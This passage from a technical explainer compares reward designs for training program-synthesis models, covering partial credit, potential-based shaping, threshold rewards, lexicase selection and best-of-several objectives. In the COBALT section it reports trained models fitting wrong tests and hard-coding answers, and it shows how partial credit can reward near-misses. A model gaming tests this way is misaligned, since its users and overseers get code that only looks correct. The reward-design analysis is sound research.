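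The way the problems were mixed may explain why it didn't. With 64 problems per update, each of the 3,521 problems came up about 14 times in the whole run and got some 220 attempts. HAS had only 742 problems, and they all called for much the same strategy, so a success on one could help with the rest. The model made about 345,000 attempts on these problems during its 450 steps of slow progress. Sun and colleagues argue that averages over mixed collections hide what happens on the hardest problems, which may need hundreds or thousands of steps.

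The type of task is a more likely explanation for the database results than the starting success rate. Most of the models that Papicchio and colleagues used already answered a fair share of the questions before training, so exact match would have had successes to reward. A database query with one column too many is usually one small edit from correct, and its score reflects that. In competition programming, a program that passes 84% of the tests may need a completely different algorithm. STOKE's search for machine code also depended on scores that reflected how close a program was to correct. Its strict score was almost useless until the designers gave credit for correct values in the wrong register.

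How much partial credit helps also depends on the learner. In the 2018 BF experiments, priority queue training solved far more tasks than policy gradient when both used the same graded score. GRPO and RLOO adjust the policy according to all the programs in a group, so misleading scores can cancel out useful ones. A system that revises one attempt at a time can use the score to decide whether to keep its latest change.

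No study described here has trained a language model to write list-processing programs and compared a positional score, the pass rate and exact match on the same tasks. Abolafia and colleagues used a positional score but did not run exact match for comparison. Cropper and Dumančić compared Hamming distance with an all-or-nothing score, but in a search that trained no policy. Li and colleagues tested only Python competition problems, with models of 4 to 7 billion parameters, and Zheng and colleagues tried partial credit only on a model that wrote its programs without tools. The warm-up that worked on HAS is also untested with credit for close outputs. HAS can't be used for that test because its programs only accept or reject, so an output can't be close without being correct.

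## Which designs help the search without changing the goal?

A designer wants partial credit to guide the search without rewarding a reliable near-miss more than an approach that sometimes succeeds. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 which additions to a reward avoid this problem in every environment. Ordinary partial credit isn't one of these additions, and they don't help every learner.

### Paying for progress

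Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, uses a bicycle example to show how a bonus for progress can go wrong. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a forward move gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1. Riding in a loop then adds to the total reward on every lap, so the best policy never reaches the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had run into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and it drove in circles around the starting point.

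The remedy is to charge as much for a backward move as a forward one earns. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the additions sum to

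$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final potential is 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The learner doesn't choose the starting state, so the total changes by the same amount whatever it does. The best policy therefore stays the best, and as Klassen notes, a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Potential-based shaping even meets the strict "unhackable" condition of Skalse and colleagues, since it leaves the whole ranking of policies intact.

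Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse. Any other added reward that depends only on the step taken makes every originally optimal policy suboptimal for some environment and true reward. Roughly, the added reward can be higher for one of two routes between the same endpoints, while the true reward may be slightly higher for the other. The result only guarantees that such a case exists, so an added reward of another form can still be harmless on a particular task.

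### Taking the credit back at the end

When a network writes a program token by token, the state is the problem plus the tokens so far. The network can't return to an earlier state, so there are no loops to exploit, and the danger is all at the end. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and a finished program $y$ keeps its partial score $s(y)$ as its potential. The total reward is then

$$R(y) + s(y) - \Phi(s_0)$$

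This is the exact-match reward plus ordinary partial credit, apart from a constant, and it can favour a near-miss in all the ways described earlier. To prevent this, the potential must drop to 0 when the program ends, so that the last step takes back everything the earlier steps paid. (With $\gamma = 1$, any other value would also do if it were the same for every finished program.)

In the HELLO task, for example, let the potential be the output's positional score so far divided by the maximum of 135. Each correct letter then raises the potential by 0.2. The second program below is the earlier near-miss that prints 6 instead of 5 as its second value.

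| Payment | Correct program | Near-miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For the five letters | +1.000 | +0.993 |
| At the end, when the potential returns to 0 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| Exact-match reward | +1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary partial credit gives no reward until the program is finished. For a potential-based reward with $\gamma = 1$ to do the same, every unfinished program would need the same potential as the empty one, and the last step would give every program $-\Phi(s_0)$. A score that gives one finished program 0.9 and another 0.2 therefore can't be potential-based. The theorem doesn't cover the positional score, edit distance, the pass rate or stage credit when a designer awards them for the finished program.

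A learner that compares only total rewards gains nothing from the safe version. In a GRPO group without a correct program, every reward changes from 0 to $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the rewards are still equal and every advantage is still 0. A priority queue for one problem ranks the programs as before. Such learners benefit from partial credit only because it gives different totals to different wrong programs, and those differences can also change the goal.

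### Learners that use the steps in between

Shaping can help a learner that updates its estimates after every step. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves this estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. With shaping, printing a correct letter raises the estimate for that action immediately, even if no program has ever succeeded.

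Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a designer can get the same effect without any extra reward, by adding $\Phi(s)$ to the learner's initial estimates. The correction that a shaped learner makes after a step is proportional to

$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

If an unshaped learner starts with $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$, its correction is

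$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\left(Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\right) - Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The two expressions are equal, so the same experience changes both sets of estimates by the same amount. The estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by the differences between estimates therefore behaves identically in both learners, and nearly all commonly used rules choose actions this way.

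A potential is thus an initial estimate of the reward still to come, which the learner corrects with experience. Wiewiora warns that if these estimates start below their true values, the time to reach a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. A partial score between 0 and 1 is usually too low for an unfinished program that can still become correct, because that program's optimal value under an exact-match reward is 1. Estimates that start too high reduce the time to first reach a goal to a polynomial in the number of states and actions if the environment is deterministic, but that helps little when there are $8^{100}$ possible programs.

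Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value, because the learner then only has to look one step ahead. For program synthesis with an exact-match reward, that potential is 1 while the tokens so far can still become a correct program and 0 afterwards. Computing it would amount to solving the task, so a designer needs a substitute. The score of the output so far can be a poor one. The BF program for reversing a list, `,[>,]+[,<.]`, prints nothing until its tenth character, so that score stays at 0 for nearly the whole program.

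Policy gradient can also use the intermediate steps, by crediting each token only with the rewards that follow it. With $\gamma = 1$, the shaped rewards after state $s_t$ add up to $R(y) - \Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline that varies with the state. This baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, and it reduces the noise if it is close to the success rate from that state. A batch of failures still provides no evidence about which failure was closest.

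### Scoring after each instruction

To reward progress, a designer needs a way to score unfinished programs. The simplest designs give these programs no reward, as Solar-Lezama (2022) explains in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*. But intermediate scores are easy to compute for machine code without loops, because the first ten instructions of such a program are themselves a program that can run.

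AlphaDev takes advantage of this. It appends one assembly instruction at a time, and after each one, as Mankowitz and colleagues explain, the system runs the program on the test sequences and computes a reward for correctness and speed. Mankowitz told The Next Web (2023) that they reward it for "finding more and more of these sequences that are sorted correctly". One scheme that fits this description pays for each change in the number of correctly placed items and adds a bonus for full correctness. If $c_t$ items are in place after $t$ instructions, $w$ is the payment per item and $b$ is the bonus, the payments for correctness add up to

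$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w\,(c_t-c_{t-1}) + b\,[\text{all correct}] = w\,(c_T-c_0) + b\,[\text{all correct}]$$

where the bracket is 1 for a fully correct program and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the task is to sort three numbers in place, and the tests are the six possible orders of 1, 2 and 3. Together the lists contain 18 items, and 6 are already in the right place before the program runs. Three compare-and-swap operations, each several instructions long, sort every list.

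| Operation | Items in place afterwards | Payment with $w = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | |
| Put the first two in order | 8 | +2 |
| Put the last two in order | 14 | +6 |
| Put the first two in order again | 18 | +4 |

The step rewards sum to 12, the final score minus the starting score. A program that stops after two operations receives 8 points. Spreading the reward over the steps therefore gives the same total as awarding the partial score at the end, and it can favour the same near-misses. To make the scheme potential-based, the designer would have to deduct the accumulated points (12 or 8) when the program ends, leaving only the bonus.

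Rewarding each change in the score can still help the search. AlphaDev trains a network to predict future rewards and uses the predictions to guide a tree search, so it learns from the reward at each step as well as the total. Keeping the partial credit also does little harm if the designers discard every incorrect program afterwards. Rewarding the score itself after each operation, instead of the change, would be worse because wasted steps would add points. The three operations would receive 8 + 14 + 18 = 40 points, and a program that wasted a step between the second and the third would receive 54.

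### A bonus for full success

For a learner that sees only totals, the simplest protection is to keep the partial score and pay an extra $b$ for a fully correct program. If an approach succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise scores 0, it beats a certain near-miss with score $s$ when

$$p\,(1+b) > s, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad b > \frac{s}{p}-1$$

For a near-miss that scores 0.9, the bonus has to exceed the following values.

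| Success rate of the risky approach | Bonus needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 8 |
| 1% | 89 |
| 0.1% | 899 |

If failures earn some credit too, the bonus can be smaller. With a 10% success rate and failures that score 0.5, the bonus only has to exceed 3.5.

Equivalently, if we divide every reward by $1+b$, the reward for a near-miss must be less than the probability that an honest attempt succeeds. This limit is awkward because that probability varies between problems, and partial credit is most needed when it is tiny. A large bonus also makes the updates noisy, since a few rare successes account for most of the reward.

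The inequality applies to learners that maximise the average reward, but not to GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose a group has eight near-misses that score 0.9 and eight risky attempts that each succeed with probability 0.1 and otherwise score 0. With probability $0.9^8$, or 43%, none of the risky attempts succeeds. The near-misses then get an advantage of +1 and the risky attempts −1, whatever the bonus. If exactly one succeeds, even an enormous bonus raises the average advantage of the eight risky attempts to only +0.26, because the division cancels the bonus's size. Averaged over all outcomes, an enormous bonus gives the risky approach an advantage of about −0.26, so GRPO still moves the policy towards the near-miss. Under an exact-match reward, the average would be +0.17. The bonus works as calculated with a method that omits the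 division, such as RLOO.

A search that uses only the order of the scores needs no bonus, because a correct program already ranks first. It may still need a rule for combining several scores. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, recommends partial credit over binary scores, because a binary score leaves many candidates tied. But it warns that the finer signal must weigh less than the real objective, or the system will pursue that signal at the objective's expense. Its example is a program that plays matches:

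$$\text{score} = \text{matches won} + w\,\frac{\text{points scored}}{\text{points possible}}, \qquad w < 1$$

A designer could add the number of tests passed to $w$ times the closeness of all the outputs together, with closeness scaled from 0 to 1 and $w$ below 1. One more passed test then always outweighs any gain in closeness. Adding up to $w$ for each test separately would break this rule. With ten tests and $w = 0.5$, a program that narrowly failed all ten would score almost 5, while one that passed three and printed nothing on the rest would score only 4.5 (1.5 for each pass). The correct version takes almost no extra computation and preserves the ranking by tests passed, but that ranking can itself be misleading.

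### Paying in a few large steps

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, chose coarser partial credit after trying the plain pass rate. They trained 8-billion-parameter models to revise programs over several rounds. In preliminary trials, models rewarded with the pass rate learned to keep writing partly correct programs. The final design pays according to thresholds:

| Tests passed | Reward for correctness |
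| --- | --- |
| All | 1 |
| At least half, but not all | 0.2 |
| Some, but fewer than half | 0 |
| None | −0.1 |

This design gives credit across tests. A near-miss that passes 90% of the tests earns 0.2 instead of 0.9. An approach that passes either every test or none then has a higher expected reward than the near-miss if it succeeds more than 27% of the time. With the plain pass rate as the reward, it would have to succeed more than 90% of the time.

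The thresholds also change the updates. In the earlier GRPO group with two cautious near-misses and two risky attempts, one a success and one a complete failure, the pass rate gave the near-misses an advantage of +0.49 each, while the risky attempts averaged −0.49. With the thresholds, the near-misses get −0.31 each and the risky attempts average +0.31. But if the group contains no correct program, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the gap between 0.2 and −0.1 count as much as a gap between 1 and 0 would.

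Chen and colleagues made such groups less common by choosing the training data carefully. For each problem, a reference model generated 16 sequences of up to three attempts. The researchers kept only the sequences with at least one correct program, and trained the model to write the next program after each partial sequence. This leaves the goal unchanged but discards the problems that the reference model never solved, where partial credit would be needed most.

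They also added a smaller reward for improvement, equal to 0.1 times the difference between the new pass rate and the best earlier one. In their set-up, this amounts to an ordinary pass-rate reward with a weight of 0.1, although it resembles potential-based shaping. All 16 programs in a group continue the same sequence, so they share the same best earlier pass rate, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The reward separates a program that passes 90% of the tests from one that passes half, but by only 0.04.

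Training raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved after the last round of revisions from 32.3% to 38.5% for Qwen3 8B and from 22.7% to 31.7% for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the thresholds contributed.

Thresholds also don't protect against bad tests. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests and counted how often a model changed its program to satisfy a wrong one. For Qwen3 8B, the count rose from 229 before training to 855 afterward, and hard-coded answers rose from 73 to 435. Including examples with wrong feedback in the training data reduced the total to 85.

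### Switching to exact match

A designer can also use partial credit only at the start and then remove it. The final stage then trains on the right goal, but the designer has to decide when to switch. The two-stage experiments showed that this can help a model learn a task it can't learn from either reward alone, but that it adds little where the model already succeeds often enough.

The share of fully correct programs is a better guide than the partial score for deciding when to switch from the partial-credit warm-up to exact match. With 64 problems per update and 16 programs per problem, a success rate of 0.1% gives about one group per update that contains a correct program, so the policy has an exact-match reward signal to learn from. If the partial score keeps rising while the share of correct programs falls, the policy is probably settling on near-misses, and a longer warm-up will make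 recovery harder. Keeping a copy of the model from before the warm-up limits the damage.

Under GRPO, fading out the partial credit gradually instead of switching it off suddenly works as intended only in groups that contain a correct program. In other groups, as with the mixed reward for database queries, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels the weight on the partial score, so the update is practically the same at a weight of 0.01 as at 1. The update disappears only when the weight reaches 0 or becomes so small that the constant in GRPO's denominator outweighs it.

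### Exact validation

Another way to protect the goal is to use the partial score to guide the search but not to decide which programs the system accepts. STOKE requires a proof of equivalence, which it attempts only for candidates with a test cost of zero, so a program that merely fits the tests can't pass as correct.

The proof needs a complete specification, which STOKE has because it starts from a working program. A handful of input-output examples doesn't provide one. Held-out tests are the usual substitute, but they can miss errors.

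For some tasks, passing a finite set of tests proves that a program is correct. Mankowitz and colleagues extended a classical result about sorting to branchless assembly programs that sort lists of a fixed length. If such a program sorts every list of zeros and ones of that length, it sorts every list of that length. This reduces the number of test sequences from 4,683 to 64 for six items, and from 47,293 to 128 for seven.

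Validation doesn't improve the ranking of programs that fail, so a search can still spend all its time in a trap. But it can help when the tests are too weak, if the validator returns an input that the candidate gets wrong. For example, one of the BF programs for deleting every 1 from a list removes only the first. With the test [1, 5, 1] added, that program would no longer get a perfect score, and the search could continue.

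### Keeping the test errors separate

Lexicase selection, a method from genetic programming, compares programs one test at a time instead of adding up their errors. To choose a parent for the next generation, it puts the tests in a random order and keeps only the programs with the smallest error on the first test. It then compares the remaining programs on the second test, and so on, until one program is left or the tests run out. If several remain, it picks one at random. It uses a new random order of tests for each parent.

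Suppose the task is to print the input value, and the five tests use the values 10, 200, 30, 180 and 90.

| Program | Errors on the five tests | Total error | Chance of selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always prints 128 | 118, 72, 98, 52, 38 | 378 | 0% |
| Right below 100, otherwise prints 0 | 0, 200, 0, 180, 0 | 380 | 60% |
| Right from 100 up, otherwise prints 255 | 245, 0, 225, 0, 165 | 635 | 40% |
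| Prints every value one too high | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0% |

The constant program has a lower total error than either of the two half-right programs, but lexicase selection never chooses it because it isn't the best on any test. Both half-right programs survive as parents, and a later program could combine them into a full solution. A fully correct program has zero error on every test, so no comparison can eliminate it. Once one is in the population, every selected parent passes all the tests.

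The program in the last row, which prints every value one too high, may be one command away from correct, yet it also has no chance of selection because some other program is exactly right on each test. Variants of the method address this by keeping programs whose error is within a small tolerance of the best. Lexicase selection can also choose a program that hard-codes the answer to one test whenever that test comes first. And because it selects parents from a population, it doesn't directly supply the single number that a policy gradient needs.

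According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve can also keep scores separate by recording the best program for each metric and maintaining a Pareto frontier, the set of programs that no other program beats on one metric without losing on another. If each test were a metric, the program that is always one too high would stay on the frontier. However, the frontier can become very large when there are many tests. Google Cloud suggests starting with a single score because it is easier to understand and debug.

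### Rewarding the best of several attempts

The last design is the objective that Bunel and colleagues used, the expected reward of the best program in a set. With an exact-match reward and $k$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, this objective is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a network solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. The slope of this objective with respect to $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. With four attempts, the slope is 3.9 at a success rate of 1% but 0.004 at 90%. Training on this objective therefore concentrates on problems that the network rarely solves and gives little weight to those it has nearly mastered.

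This objective favours variety. A policy that always solves one of two problems and never solves the other has an average success rate of 50%, whether it gets one attempt or four. A policy that solves each problem half the time also averages 50% with one attempt, but reaches 94% with four.

Partial credit is less harmful under this objective, because a risky attempt can fail without lowering the reward if another program in the set scores well. But it can still lead the network to write mostly near-misses. Suppose the network makes four attempts, and each is either a near-miss that scores 0.9 or a risky attempt that succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise scores 0. The expected best score is highest when the network writes the near-miss about three quarters of the time. Its chance of at least one correct program is then about 10%, compared with 34% if every attempt were risky. If all attempts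 had to be of the same kind, the risky kind would have the higher expected best score only with 22 or more attempts.

Rewarding a set of attempts when at least one is an exact match fits the real goal if the system can check its candidates reliably. It is a poor choice if the user gets only one program or the checker can't recognise the correct one, because this reward does less to make each individual attempt reliable. It also gives no signal when every attempt fails, so it doesn't help the network find its first correct program.
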